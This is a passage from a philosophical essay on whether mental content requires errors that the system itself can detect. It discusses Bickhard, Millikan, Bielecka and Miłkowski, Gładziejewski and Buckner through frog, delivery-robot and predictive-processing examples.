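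Bickhard replies that this cannot be a causal explanation, because the correlation between C and F cannot have effects inside an organism that has no access to it. He thinks Dretske's account therefore needs an outside observer to connect C with F, and that the observer's own representations remain unexplained. But learning does not require the animal to detect a correlation. Each time the learning frog snaps when an insect is there, food reaches its mouth and strengthens the link. The correlation has its effect through those separate meals, without an observer.

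Bickhard's argument about the present is stronger. Two frogs with the same connections will snap at the same things, whatever their histories. Dretske can explain why one frog's connections exist, but that history adds nothing to the causes at work today. This is a problem for someone who wants content itself to alter what the animal does next, but not for someone who wants to explain why a mechanism exists or why it tends to succeed.

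### Does selection presuppose what it should explain?

Bickhard also argues that historical theories are circular. An organ must already do something useful before natural selection can give it a function, or there would be nothing to select. He says that usefulness is a normative notion, because it involves something going well or badly for the organism, so the theory assumes the kind of normativity it is meant to explain.

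A function theorist can describe the early stage without that notion. Some animals had a certain organ, it helped to keep them alive, and they left more descendants than animals without it. The word "useful" summarizes these causal and statistical facts and can be omitted. On this account, the first such organ had no function, just as the new lion's heart has none, and functions arose as selection continued. The circularity charge succeeds only if contributing to survival already makes a process functional. That is Bickhard's own theory of function, and it needs a separate defence.

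Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a related objection about how a physical system first comes to have representations. Wu grants that natural selection presupposes no representation, but locates the problem in the condition that the rest of the system must use a state in the right way. If this means using it as a representation, the theory assumes a system that already represents. Teleosemantics could then explain what existing representations mean, but not how the first ones arose.

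The frog suggests how to describe such use without assuming content. A mutation in some ancestor could have connected a cell sensitive to moving specks to the muscles of the tongue. When the cell fired, the tongue would move and the animal would sometimes eat, and its descendants would inherit the connection. Nothing would have to treat the cell's activity as meaning "food" at any stage. On Millikan's theory, the signal acquires content as selection gives the connection its function.

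Wu, however, defines a richer kind of state. One condition is that the system's own organisation must recognise a failure as a failure, so that error is more than a mismatch that an observer sees. The frog's signal does not meet this condition, and no theory on which the frog errs unknowingly requires it to. Wu's argument shows that a function theorist who wants to explain the richer kind of state must explain more than selection. It leaves open whether the frog's signal has content in a weaker sense, because Wu does not offer the definition as the only legitimate meaning of "representation".

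### Failure and falsehood

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree with function theorists that evolution designed the frog's signal to guide its tongue towards certain things, and that the signal can fail. But they deny that a failed signal is false. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, identify two requirements for content in this objection. A state with content must be capable of being true or false, and it must present its object in a particular way. For example, someone can believe that the evening star is bright while doubting that the morning star is, although both are Venus. Hutto and Myin hold that biological function meets neither requirement. In their view, basic minds have no content, and content depends on social practices such as making claims.

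Mann and Pain reply that the objection about truth works best against theories that build content by adding a function to a correlation, as Dretske's and Neander's arguably do. Critics say a state might have the function of correlating with flies without thereby having a condition under which it is correct. In Millikan's theory, by contrast, the signal's producer and its user evolved together, and their joint design determines which state of affairs each signal is supposed to match. If the match fails, as it does when the frog snaps at the shadow, the signal is false, and its falsehood explains why the frog caught nothing. Mann and Pain ask what more a truth condition would need to do, and if the critics cannot say, the two sides disagree only about wording.

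Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content must supply ways of presenting an object, since Millikan accounts for cases like Venus without them. Hutto and Myin's remaining argument comes from Fodor. If all and only the small, dark, moving things in a pond were flies, selection for catching flies would also be selection for catching small, dark, moving things, and the history of selection would not settle which description was right. Millikan can answer that the snap helped frogs survive because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was dark. That may determine what the signal is about, but it does not give the frog a way of thinking about that object.

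John Haugeland raised a different doubt about biological error. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most poisonous ones are yellow. Every bird also avoids butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes, though these are generally edible. Haugeland argued that we have no biological grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow. At most, we can say that the birds' detection mechanism has a design limitation.

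Haugeland may be right that the state does not mean "yellow". But on Millikan's theory it would more plausibly mean "poisonous", because avoiding a butterfly helps a bird only when the butterfly is poisonous. The state would then be false almost every time any bird of the species sees a striped butterfly, much as most of Papineau's eagle calls are false. A whole species can keep making the same error as long as the response does more good than harm.

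Haugeland's own account is stricter. It holds that an agent genuinely represents things only if it is committed to their behaving consistently and can test the same property in more than one way. A person who doubts a butterfly's colour might look again, use an instrument or compare it with another butterfly. Mann and Pain suggest that such commitments might also rest on functions. Even if they do, the birds in Haugeland's example have only one test for colour, so they could not detect that it had given the wrong result.

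Bickhard criticizes Millikan's account for the same lack. He grants that it easily allows for error, because past history fixes the content and the present situation may not fit it, but he objects that the organism cannot compare the two. A biologist who knows what the signal helped ancestral frogs to catch, and who can see the shadow, can tell that the signal is false. The frog has no access to that history, and when it snaps, the signal is its only guide to whether there is food in front of it.

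## Why would content require errors that the system itself can detect?

In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard bases a general argument on the frog's lack of access to its own history. He requires that a representation can be wrong in a way that the system using it can detect, a criterion he calls system-detectable error, whereas other philosophers require only that it can be wrong. If he is right, theories based on correlation or evolutionary history cannot explain original content, however well they handle painted doorways and shadows.

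We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. A state represents something for a system only if it can be "not in error" for that system.
2. A state can be "not in error" for a system only if it can also be in error for that system.
3. A state can be in error for a system only if the system can, at least potentially, detect the error. (Bickhard leaves this step implicit.)
4. If correlations, asymmetric dependencies or histories fix a state's content, a system could detect an error only by comparing them with the present case.
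5. No animal or machine can make that comparison.
6. So on those theories no state represents anything for the system. At most, it represents something for an observer who can see both the system and its surroundings.

Bickhard thinks a trained neural network is no better able than the frog to make this comparison. It sorts its inputs into classes but doesn't represent what in the world produces them. On his view, the delivery robot's D represents doorways only for the engineers.

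The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the first two are fairly secure. The possibility of error makes more sense as a requirement on kinds of state, or on abilities, than on single states. The belief that 7 is prime, like any belief in a necessary truth, could not have been wrong, but a person who holds it can still make a mistake of the same kind, such as believing that 91 is prime.

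### What "for the system" means

The implicit step from an error being "for" a system to the system being able to detect it is much less secure. An error might be "for" a system because it belongs to the system, meaning that the false state occurs inside the system, guides its behavior and harms it. Or it might be "for" the system because the system can register it. An error can belong to a system that cannot register it, just as high blood pressure is bad for a patient who has no means of measuring it. When the frog's own signal misfires at a shadow, the frog goes hungry even if it never registers a mistake.

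Bickhard's opening premises are plausible if "for the system" means "belonging to the system", but the conclusion that the system must be able to detect its errors requires the phrase to mean "available to the system". The phrase therefore changes meaning partway through the argument, unless Bickhard can show that an error belongs to a system only when the system can detect it.

He conflates the two because the only alternative he sees to content for the system is content for an observer, user or designer. The biologist can tell that the frog's signal is false and the frog can't, so Bickhard concludes that the error exists only for the biologist. But facts could make the signal false without anyone assessing them. Bickhard writes that only an observer could "determine" whether a horse had set off the COW state in error. That is true if "determine" means "find out", but it doesn't follow that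 the observer makes it an error. A frog can have a parasite before a vet looks, even if only a vet could find it.

Bickhard has a better reply. If nothing in the frog can respond to the falsity of its signal, calling the signal false seems to add nothing to a causal explanation of how the frog works. This reply needs its own defence, and the philosophers Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski have since offered one, discussed below.

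### Detecting an error without inspecting what fixes content

Frogs cannot review their evolutionary history and robots cannot survey the conditional probabilities of their own signals, and covariation theorists never claimed they could. *Misinformation* (1989) describes their project as an "unashamedly reductive explanation" of content by causal, lawlike or merely regular correlation. A reductive explanation states what something consists in. Water consists of H2O, but people could recognize it long before they knew any chemistry. Bickhard complains that none of these theorists tries to explain system-detectable error. They can answer that they were explaining what content is, and that how a system checks its states is a separate question.

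A system can also detect an error without inspecting whatever fixes the content. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge can open the door and find none, without having a theory of why the belief is about milk. On Millikan's theory, a frog that registered its empty mouth and then relied less on its signal would be responding to evidence that the signal was false, even if it knew nothing about its ancestors. So Bickhard is wrong to assume that if history fixes a signal's content, a system must examine that history to detect errors.

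His reply is that even if the frog had access to its content, it would have to compare that content with what is really in front of it, and it has access to what is there only by representing it. The empty mouth produces another internal state, and a theory must say what that state is about.

But Bickhard's own theory, interactivism, also relies on indirect evidence. He holds that the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, rather than a fly. A failed attempt shows only that at least one condition for success was missing, and the frog can't tell which. A function theorist can use the same test. For Bickhard, though, the failed anticipation is itself the state with content, whereas for Millikan the failed meal is evidence about content that earlier meals determined.

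### What learning requires

Bickhard supports the criterion by arguing that a system cannot correct errors it cannot detect, and so cannot learn from them. Animals and machines do learn, so he concludes that any theory that leaves no room for errors the system can detect is false.

This shows less than he needs. It may show that a system that learns by correcting its representations must register some of its errors, but it doesn't show that a state in a system that never learns has no content. Nor does it show that a theory of content must explain how the system detects errors. Similarly, a theory of what makes sentences true doesn't have to explain how proofreaders find mistakes.

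Learning may also require only an error signal, with no access to what the corrected state means. Suppose the engineers let the delivery robot adjust D after each attempt to drive through an opening. Let y be 1 if the robot gets through and 0 if it hits a wall. A simple learning rule changes the weight w on an input x by

new w = w − η(D − y)x,

where η sets the size of each step. At the painted doorway D is 0.9 and y is 0. With x = 1 and η = 0.1, the weight falls by 0.09, so D will be slightly lower next time. After enough collisions the robot stops driving at the painting. The rule subtracts one number from another, and would work in the same way if D meant something else or nothing at all.

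Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality* (2024), accept this point although they are sympathetic to Bickhard. They allow that a control system can revise its model through negative feedback without being sensitive to the model's content. Machine learning also works by computing the difference between expected and actual values, and in their view this doesn't make the data structure a genuine representation. They add that many trained networks detect no discrepancies when in use, because they no longer change.

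Bickhard could reply that an engineer who supplies y is the one who detects the error. He holds that any learning without system-detectable error is "pre-formed or pre-designed", which fits a network that learns from photographs with human labels. That description fits less well when y comes from the robot's own bump sensor. If he counts the sensor's signal as error detection, very simple machines meet his criterion. If he requires more than an error signal, the fact that learning occurs doesn't show that the further requirement is necessary.

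### The sceptic's comparison

Radical sceptics argue that nobody can check their own representations. To do so, a person would have to step outside themselves, see the world as it is and compare it with how they represent it. Any check they make uses more representations, so it is circular. In 2009 Bickhard wrote that explaining how a system can detect its own errors is equivalent to escaping this argument. He thinks philosophers cannot dismiss the problem as unsolvable, because if the sceptical argument were sound, learning would also be impossible.

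He avoids this problem by changing what the system compares. An interactive system anticipates that a certain action will bring about one of a set of internal states. It acts, and either enters one of those states or doesn't. The anticipation and the outcome are both inside the system, and it can react to a difference between them without having to represent the outcome.

A sceptic will ask how the system can tell whether an anticipation failed because of the world or because of a faulty sensor. Bickhard requires only that systems detect error "however fallibly and occasionally", so the system doesn't need to be certain. But if fallible, indirect detection is enough, the sceptical argument no longer counts against covariation and function theories in particular, because two states inside a system can disagree whatever theory explains their contents.

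### Bickhard's five requirements

By 2009 Bickhard had expanded the criterion into five requirements for any theory of representation:

1. System-detectable error. The system must be able to detect errors in its own representations.
2. Functionally accessible content. What a representation says must be able to affect the system's processing.
3. A functionally comparable target. The system must be able to compare the content with whatever it is representing.
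4. Internally related content. The state could not be the state it is without that content, just as an arc of a circle could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's centre.
5. Emergent representation. The theory must allow content to arise from things that have none, because there were no representations thirteen billion years ago and there are some now.

Bickhard derives most of this list from the requirement that the system be able to detect its own errors. To detect an error, the system needs access to the content and to something it can compare the content with. Some states must also have content that they don't borrow from other states, or the borrowing would go on forever. Whatever creates such a state also creates its content, so content is emergent.

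Apart from emergence, which anyone who wants to naturalise content has to explain, the list is therefore only as strong as the demand for detection. Function theorists have a particular reason to reject the demand for internally related content, because they think of content as a relation to past selection that nothing has to interpret. Similarly, a woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter gives birth in another city, even though nothing in her own body changes and nobody has to interpret her as a grandmother. The regress begins only if a signal cannot mean anything until something recognises what it means.

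### Checking states for coherence

Bielecka and Miłkowski defend error detection on different grounds in a 2020 chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*. They start from a theory on which a representational mechanism has a biological function that depends on whether its states are true, accurate or satisfied. If the mechanism contains or interacts with an error-detection mechanism, the truth or falsity of its states affects what happens next in the system. Truth and falsity are therefore causally relevant in the system, whether or not an observer evaluates them. Content is then arguably causally relevant too, since what a state represents helps determine whether it is true.

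The argument would be circular if the detector had to understand the states it checks or have direct access to the world. Bielecka and Miłkowski avoid this by making detection a check for coherence, which they describe as purely computational. Their 2024 paper gives the example of the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Its spinning weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve. If a bent link makes the governor respond to 120 revolutions per minute as it should respond to 100, it will hold the engine at the wrong speed and nothing in it will register the fault. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators and flag the difference if one reads 100 and the other 120. It could do this without checking either reading against the engine's actual speed.

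A flag is only fallible evidence. Suppose each indicator is wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, and that two wrong readings never happen to agree. Then

P(flag) = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

A flag appears whenever the first indicator is wrong, so the probability that it is wrong, given a flag, is 0.05/0.0975, or about 51 percent. The flag raises that probability from 5 percent but doesn't show which indicator is wrong. A third indicator would usually identify it.

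In this set-up, the probability of a flag is 100 percent when the first indicator is wrong and 5 percent when it is right, and tampering with the indicator would change what the controller did next. By ordinary standards, that makes the falsity of the reading causally relevant, which answers the objection that disagreement between the indicators, rather than falsity, causes the flag. This causal relevance depends on the indicators being independent. If both ran off the same worn belt, they would be wrong together and agree, so the falsity of their readings would change nothing inside the controller.

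The 2020 chapter also appeals to an experiment on zebra finches at Cornell University, which Offord describes in *Neural Activity Reflects a Bird's Perception of How Well It Sings*. The researchers distorted particular syllables as the birds heard themselves sing. Certain neurons reduced their dopamine signals at the distorted syllables, and increased them when a syllable that had sounded wrong on earlier attempts sounded right. Because the researchers introduced the distortion, the neurons' response did not depend on a real mistake in the singing. The result also leaves open whether the birds detected an error in a representation or only in a performance. Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that detecting a discrepancy doesn't always involve intentionality, the property of being about something.

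Coherence can also coexist with widespread error, as in a consistent but false set of memories. In *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's work, Paweł Gładziejewski considers cases in which a system makes its states more coherent and ends up with false ones. He argues that these cases only seem to count against coherence as a basis for what he calls epistemic hygiene.

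Coherence checking does not explain where content comes from. A reading of 100 revolutions per minute conflicts with a reading of 120, but not with a temperature of 20 degrees. The circuit can subtract any pair of numbers, but subtraction checks accuracy only because both indicators are supposed to track the speed of the same engine, and something other than the subtraction has to make that so. In a blog post about her book *Błądzę, więc myślę* ("I err, therefore I think"), Krystyna Bielecka says that she develops the coherence model within teleosemantics. She adds an inconsistency condition to Bickhard's idea of system-detectable error, on which a system has access to the adequacy of its representations as long as it can detect inconsistent information. She treats detectable error as a sign that the system has access to its contents. She therefore agrees with Bickhard on detection, but uses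 the kind of theory that he thinks can't provide content for a system.

The causal argument shows that if a system checks its states in the right way, their truth and falsity affect its processing, but it doesn't show that states without such a check have no content. Even without a check, the truth of the delivery robot's D helps to explain why the robot gets through an opening. A check would add a further effect on how the robot treats D afterwards. Bielecka and Miłkowski would need another premise to show that content requires this further effect, and a function theorist has no obvious reason to accept that premise.

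### Rational agents who fail

In their 2024 paper, Bielecka and Miłkowski argue from rationality. They call an agent instrumentally rational if it can select appropriate means to its goals. If such an agent also represents its situation well enough, it will choose means that are likely to work. Sometimes it chooses means that are not likely to work, so on those occasions it has not represented its situation well enough.

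In Bielecka and Miłkowski's example, Alice waits at an unmarked pole for the 9:05 bus to her university, but the operator cancelled the service the day before. If we can't attribute to her a false belief about the bus, we have to call her irrational for waiting. The same applies to a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already removed, and to people in experiments who hold back an action because of masked signals, which they don't consciously notice. Bielecka and Miłkowski infer that unconscious mechanisms can also misrepresent a situation and correct themselves.

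This reasoning has a gap, because an agent that doesn't represent its situation well enough may be misrepresenting it or may not be representing it at all. Alice's case is clearly misrepresentation, since she went to that pole at that time because of what she remembered. With the masked signals, a critic could say that an unconscious mechanism responds to the stimulus in a way that usually works and sometimes fails, with no false content involved. Bielecka and Miłkowski answer that learning from mistakes requires at least rudimentary representation, but they concede that a system can adapt through feedback without any sensitivity to content. They therefore need evidence that the unconscious mechanism does more than adapt, for instance that it checks the accuracy of a state against several sources.

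Alice's belief is false from the moment she sits down, before she has any sign of trouble, so the argument from her case doesn't make an error depend on her detecting it. Early in the paper, Bielecka and Miłkowski treat the ability to detect errors as evidence for what a system's states mean. They find the same idea in Fodor, who remarked that Macbeth sometimes startles at a dagger that isn't there but can recover, whereas a frog can't tell flies from pellets. They make a stronger claim when they discuss the Watt governor. They say that a governor that fails has only malfunctioned, and that misrepresentation differs from mere malfunction because the mechanism responds to the accuracy of its states.

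### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, asks what a part of a mechanism must do to earn the name "representation". He proposes four conditions:

- Structural resemblance. Relations among parts of the vehicle mirror relations in the thing represented, and the mechanism's success depends on the match.
- Action guidance. Another part of the mechanism uses the vehicle to adapt its activity to conditions outside.
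- Decouplability. The vehicle can do this when neither it nor the part that uses it is in causal contact with the thing represented.
- Error detection. The mechanism can detect that the vehicle is false or inaccurate.

Gładziejewski illustrates his conditions with a toy car that has to drive along an S-shaped track. Inside the car, a rudder moves along a groove of the same shape and turns the wheels. The groove thus resembles the track and guides the steering, although neither the groove nor the steering wheel touches the track. A key also works only if its shape matches a lock, but nobody thinks that a key represents a lock, so he adds the last two conditions. The simple car cannot detect a wrong groove, but a more elaborate version has a detector that stops the car if it keeps hitting the sides of the track and switches it to another groove.

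Bickhard's answer to the sceptic's problem applies to this car. The car can detect that an action based on the groove has failed, even though it cannot inspect the resemblance between groove and track. Gładziejewski adds that the detector only has to react reliably when the groove fails. It need not represent the fact that the groove is wrong, so he isn't explaining one representation by another.

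Gładziejewski offers the four conditions as together sufficient for representation, but not as a definition, since none is individually necessary. He thinks the concept of representation is probably organised around typical cases, such as maps, and that a mechanism meeting all four conditions is similar enough to those cases to count. Some of his wording is stronger, as when he writes that a genuinely representational mechanism "needs" resources for detecting error. When he later argues that the brain's predictive models are representations, he describes them as structures that "afford" error detection. Miłkowski, in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, objects to the claim that only structural representations are genuine, and considers Gładziejewski's first formulation of one of the conditions too strong.

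### How strong is the condition?

The error-detection condition thus covers several different claims. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, which argues against the condition, formulates it as the claim that a state R is a representation for a system S only if S is capable of detecting errors in tokenings (particular occurrences) of R. This wording leaves open what "capable" means and whether the system must be able to detect errors in every tokening or only in some.

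According to Bielecka and Miłkowski, Donald Davidson held that a creature truly errs only if it recognises the error. Bickhard requires only that the system be able to detect the error. Its current organisation must make detection possible, because otherwise the delivery robot would qualify just because its engineers could one day install a better program.

If the condition applied to every use of a state, an error the system could not discover would not be an error. Suppose the robot can learn from collisions, but D rises at a painted doorway behind thick glass, where the robot can't go. D would then have content in the open corridor but not in front of the glass, which seems arbitrary. Requiring that the system can detect some errors in states of that type is more plausible. Bielecka's doctoral thesis, *The Significance of Misrepresentation for Theories of Mental Representation* (2016),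 applies the condition to the whole system, as a necessary condition of its ability to represent. If that is read literally, a robot that could detect errors in its battery gauge might satisfy the condition for D as well, even if it could not detect D's errors.

The positions also differ in what a system lacks if it cannot detect its errors:

| Source | What the system must be able to do | What is missing otherwise |
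|---|---|---|
| Bickhard | Detect some errors, however fallibly | Representation for the system, though an observer may still use the state as one |
| *The Significance of Misrepresentation for Theories of Mental Representation* | Detect errors in its own representations | The ability to represent |
| Gładziejewski | Detect that a vehicle is false or inaccurate, for instance through failed action | One of four marks of a typical representation |
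| Bielecka and Miłkowski | Respond to the accuracy of its states | Misrepresentation, as opposed to malfunction |

The arguments for requiring detection are strongest when they concern one grade of content. A system that can detect some of its errors has a kind of access to the correctness of its states that the frog may lack, and this access changes what the system can do and how we should explain it. Bickhard's premises and the coherence argument do not rule out a simpler grade, in which a state is true or false because of its function and the system cannot tell which. If we reserve the word "representation" for the higher grade, the delivery robot's D is not a representation, but it may still be wrong about the painted doorway in the same way that the frog's signal is wrong about the shadow.

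## How could a machine find out that its own representation is wrong?

When the delivery robot hits a wall, nothing connects the bump to D. Several designs would connect them, all by giving the machine an expectation that its later states can contradict. The designs differ in what the machine expects and in what changes when the expectation fails.

### A machine with two final states

In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard describes a simple machine. One part, which he calls a differentiator, interacts with its surroundings and ends in one of two internal states, A or B. The result depends partly on the surroundings, so it sorts environments into two classes. A larger system with goals then uses the result. When goal G202 is active, the system runs strategy S27 if the differentiator has ended in A and strategy S433 if it has ended in B.

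Bickhard separates contact from content. The differentiator gives the machine contact with its environment, and an observer could work out which environments produce A. But he denies that sorting environments gives the machine any content about them, and he makes the same objection to trained neural networks. Content comes from what the machine does next. Running S27 after A presupposes that S27 will work in environments that produce A, which can be false. If S27 runs and the machine doesn't reach its goal, the failure is evidence against that assumption, and the machine can respond to it.

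The account would be circular if the machine had to represent its goal. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard avoids this with pointers, which in a computer are stored addresses. One pointer points to the routine that would carry out an action. Another points to the internal state in which the action should end, so the machine doesn't have to represent that state. Anticipating that end state presupposes that the environment meets the conditions for the action to succeed, but nothing in the machine spells those conditions out. Bickhard calls this implicit representation.

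The engineers could convert the delivery robot with a few lines of code. Its camera network is the differentiator, and "D high" and "D low" are the two final states. When the robot's goal is to reach the next room, a high D selects driving forward and a low D selects following the wall. The engineers add an internal state, PASSED, which the robot enters once its wheels have carried it two metres without a bump. A high D now points to both the driving routine and PASSED. At a real doorway, the robot drives forward and enters PASSED. At the painted doorway, it hits the wall after half a metre and never enters PASSED. A comparison circuit registers the difference and reduces D's influence on steering at that spot, so the robot follows the wall the next time it comes down the corridor.

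### Salt, sugar and painted wrinkles

The converted robot has only one expectation about what a high D indicates, and it can discover a mistake only by failing at something. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya designed a network that attaches several expectations to each hypothesis. Most things show only some of their properties at a time. Salt, for example, looks white when someone looks at it and tastes salty when someone tastes it. The network stores these facts as patterns, such as "looking, white" and "tasting, salty". If the hypothesis "salt" is right, the elements of a pattern should be mostly present together or mostly absent together. A pattern becomes applicable when half of its elements are present.

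Suppose the network receives signals from some white grains that are really sugar:

1. "Looking" and "white" are both active, which completes a pattern and can activate the unit for salt. That unit sustains its own activity and inhibits the competing unit for sugar.
2. Something tastes the grains. "Tasting" is active, so "salty" should be active too.
3. "Salty" stays inactive, and an error unit signals a missing element. "Sweet" becomes active although the salt hypothesis doesn't account for it, and an error unit of another kind signals an unexpected element.
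4. The error units together inhibit the salt unit. The sugar unit, whose patterns fit both the look and the taste, can then take over.

The network needs the signal for unexpected elements because nobody could list everything that salt doesn't do, such as burn or grow mould. The network therefore treats anything that no active hypothesis accounts for as evidence against the current one. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated the circuit for these two concepts, which shows that the mechanism can run but not how well it would work with thousands.

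They contrast this design with feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. One such network is the classifier that classified a young face with painted wrinkles as old. They argue that it made no mistake from its own perspective, because it responds to something visible and makes no assumptions about hidden properties that could later prove false.

But painted wrinkles aren't wrinkles, so if the network's output indicates wrinkles, it is wrong about this face, just as it would be if it indicated age. The network is free of error only if its output indicates nothing more than a certain pattern of lines in an image. A function theorist has no reason to accept that reading, because training may have given the output the function of tracking age. Still, the example shows that nothing in the network could register the mistake. A network could register one if it also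 predicted how the face would look after a wash and compared that prediction with the next photograph.

More sophisticated statistics alone wouldn't be enough. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya imagine an agent that can do nothing except look at one of two balls, red ball A or green ball B, and infer which it is seeing. Even if the agent used Bayes' theorem to do this, "ball A" would be little more than a label for redness, because the agent has no other expectations about ball A that could prove false.

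### Prediction error

The error units in the salt network resemble those in predictive processing, a theory of the brain that some philosophers extend to all cognition. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe a hierarchy of models in which each model sends predictions to the level below, and the lowest level predicts sensory input. Differences between prediction and input travel back up as prediction error. In their example, someone wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. They turn on the light, and the new input doesn't match what a figure would produce. The error falls when the brain switches to the hypothesis that the figure is a pile of clothes on a chair.

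A prediction error doesn't always indicate a false representation. On this theory, the brain also produces movement by predicting the sensations of an action, such as reaching for the light switch, and then moving the body until the error disappears. The error at the start of the movement shows only that the person hasn't moved yet.

Even in perception, a prediction can be wrong in two ways. Kiefer and Hohwy (2018), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, distinguish a mismatch between states inside the system from a mismatch with the world, and propose a measure for each. Let p(h | e) be the probability that the system's own model gives to hypothesis h after evidence e. Calculating this exactly is often too hard, so the system uses an approximation, q(h). Their internal measure of misrepresentation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

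KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) log2 [q(h) / p(h | e)],

which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

Suppose the robot's quick estimate gives 0.9 to "doorway" and 0.1 to "picture", while its full model of the building implies 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.33 bits. The robot can reduce it without calculating p(h | e), because

log2 p(e) = KL(q ‖ p) + L, where L = Σ q(h) log2 [p(e, h) / q(h)].

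The left side is fixed once the evidence is observed, so any change to q that raises L lowers the divergence by the same amount. If the model gives this input a probability of 0.1, moving the estimate to 0.6 and 0.4 raises L from −3.65 to −3.32 and reduces the divergence to zero.

The external measure compares the model's probabilities with the true ones, which the actual causes determine. Suppose pictures produce 80 percent of inputs like this one. The true probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the model's 0.6 and 0.4 diverge from them by 0.55 bits, although the internal measure is now zero. An outside observer could in principle calculate this divergence, but the robot can't.

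Kiefer and Hohwy reply that the model changes through learning. Each collision is improbable under a model that gives a doorway high probability, so the model should give more weight to pictures as collisions accumulate. They expect the internal measure to track the external one over time, but the two can diverge on a single occasion. If there is a doorway ahead this time, the robot's first estimate of 0.9 was closer to the truth than its corrected estimate of 0.6. The internal measure therefore detects a poor inference from the model, which is often a sign of falsehood but isn't the same as falsehood.

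Kiefer and Hohwy also use long-run learning to reply to the disjunction problem. In their example, a system has a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis instead of separate hypotheses for dogs and sheep. The single hypothesis may fit a blurred glimpse just as well, but it predicts worse over time because it averages out the differences between the animals.

The same would happen to a robot with a single hypothesis for doorways and pictures. Suppose nine drives in ten carry it three metres, and the tenth ends at a painted wall after one metre. A single bell curve fitted to these distances has a mean of 2.8 metres and a standard deviation of 0.6, so it gives substantial probability to drives ending at about 2.5 metres, where none do. Separate hypotheses would predict the distances better. This gives the robot a reason to distinguish doorways from pictures, but only if it has some input that differs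 between them.

### Content that depends on future corrections

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, uses a system's corrections to determine what its states are about. On his theory, a state's content is the property that the state would very probably come to indicate better in the system's environment if error-correcting learning changed it. The state has this content before the learning finishes.

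Buckner's example is a system whose state DUCK becomes active at a plastic decoy. Because of earlier learning, the system expects quacking and feathers. It detects no quacking, and might respond by giving quacking more weight in future. If such corrections steadily make DUCK a better indicator of ducks, then DUCK was already about ducks when the decoy activated it, and its response to the decoy was an error. The system calculates its errors by comparing its present expectations with its present input, so it doesn't need the final content in advance. The account therefore avoids both circularity and backwards causation, though it may seem to involve them.

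The delivery robot can show such a path exactly. Suppose D depends on two inputs. One is a door-shaped outline, which doorways and paintings share. The other is parallax, the shift of near things against far things as the robot moves, which only a real opening produces. Then

D = w₁ × outline + w₂ × parallax,

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if not. The robot uses the learning rule described earlier, with its own PASSED state and bump sensor supplying the result y. At first w₁ is 0.9 and w₂ is 0, so D is 0.9 at a painting. Collisions lower w₁, and successful drives raise both weights whenever D is below 1. The corrections stop only when w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, at which point D is 1 at every real opening and 0 at every painting. On Buckner's theory, D is about real openings even on the first day, while it still fires at the painted wall.

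Without the parallax input, the robot can never tell real openings from other door-shaped outlines. Collisions lower w₁ and successes raise it, so it ends up fluctuating around the proportion of door-shaped outlines that are real openings. Buckner wouldn't then say that D is about real openings, because he doesn't assign contents that go beyond what a system could learn to discriminate. Similarly, he holds that a frog that will snap at pellets forever lacks this kind of content. He says his requirement is stricter than Bielecka and Miłkowski's, because the system must both detect the error and be disposed to make it less likely in future.

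The theory also deals with Fodor's objection about dogs and foxes. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past didn't settle whether her state meant "cat" or something broader. But children who make this mistake reliably learn to correct it, so Buckner concludes that her state already meant "cat".

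This makes content depend on surroundings that the system may not have met yet. Suppose two identical robots are shipped to different offices, one with doorways painted on the walls and one without. Corrections in the first office would make D track real openings. In the second, outlines and openings always occur together, so no correction would separate them. The two D's could therefore differ in content before either robot has moved. Bickhard objected that evolutionary history makes no difference to what an organism does now, and the same objection applies to a future environment. Buckner can answer that the disposition to revise is part of the robot's present organisation. That is true of the learning rule, but the direction of the revisions also depends on the building.

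Buckner doesn't offer a complete replacement for function theories. His definition applies to learning that functions properly, so he needs an account of proper functioning. He also assumes that the simpler states DUCK is built from, such as those for quacking and feathers, already have content from evolution or earlier learning. He allows several kinds of content, and a frog may have one of the simpler kinds.

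Buckner argues that the theory can guide experiments, and cites one on ravens that he took part in. The birds first learned to look through a peephole to find and steal hidden food. Later, they hid food beside a covered window while a loudspeaker behind it played the sounds of other ravens. When the peephole was open, they behaved much as they did when another raven was visibly watching. Buckner infers that they represent seeing rather than the direction of a gaze, because there was no gaze to observe. The result is good evidence that the birds can apply what they know to a new cue, but weaker evidence for a theory based on error, since the ravens weren't correcting a mistake.

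### Finding the fault

Like the frog after a failed snap, the robot can't tell from one failure what went wrong. It may have failed to enter PASSED because the doorway was only a painting, because someone stepped into a real doorway, or because its bump sensor was stuck. If it always responds by trusting D less, it will sometimes revise a state that was accurate.

Bickhard's theory limits the problem by assigning very modest content. On his account, a high D means something like "driving forward here will work", not "doorway". The painting and the person both make that false, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. The stuck sensor is a harder case, because the opening was clear and the robot still registered a failure. Bickhard requires only fallible detection, so he can treat this as a false alarm.

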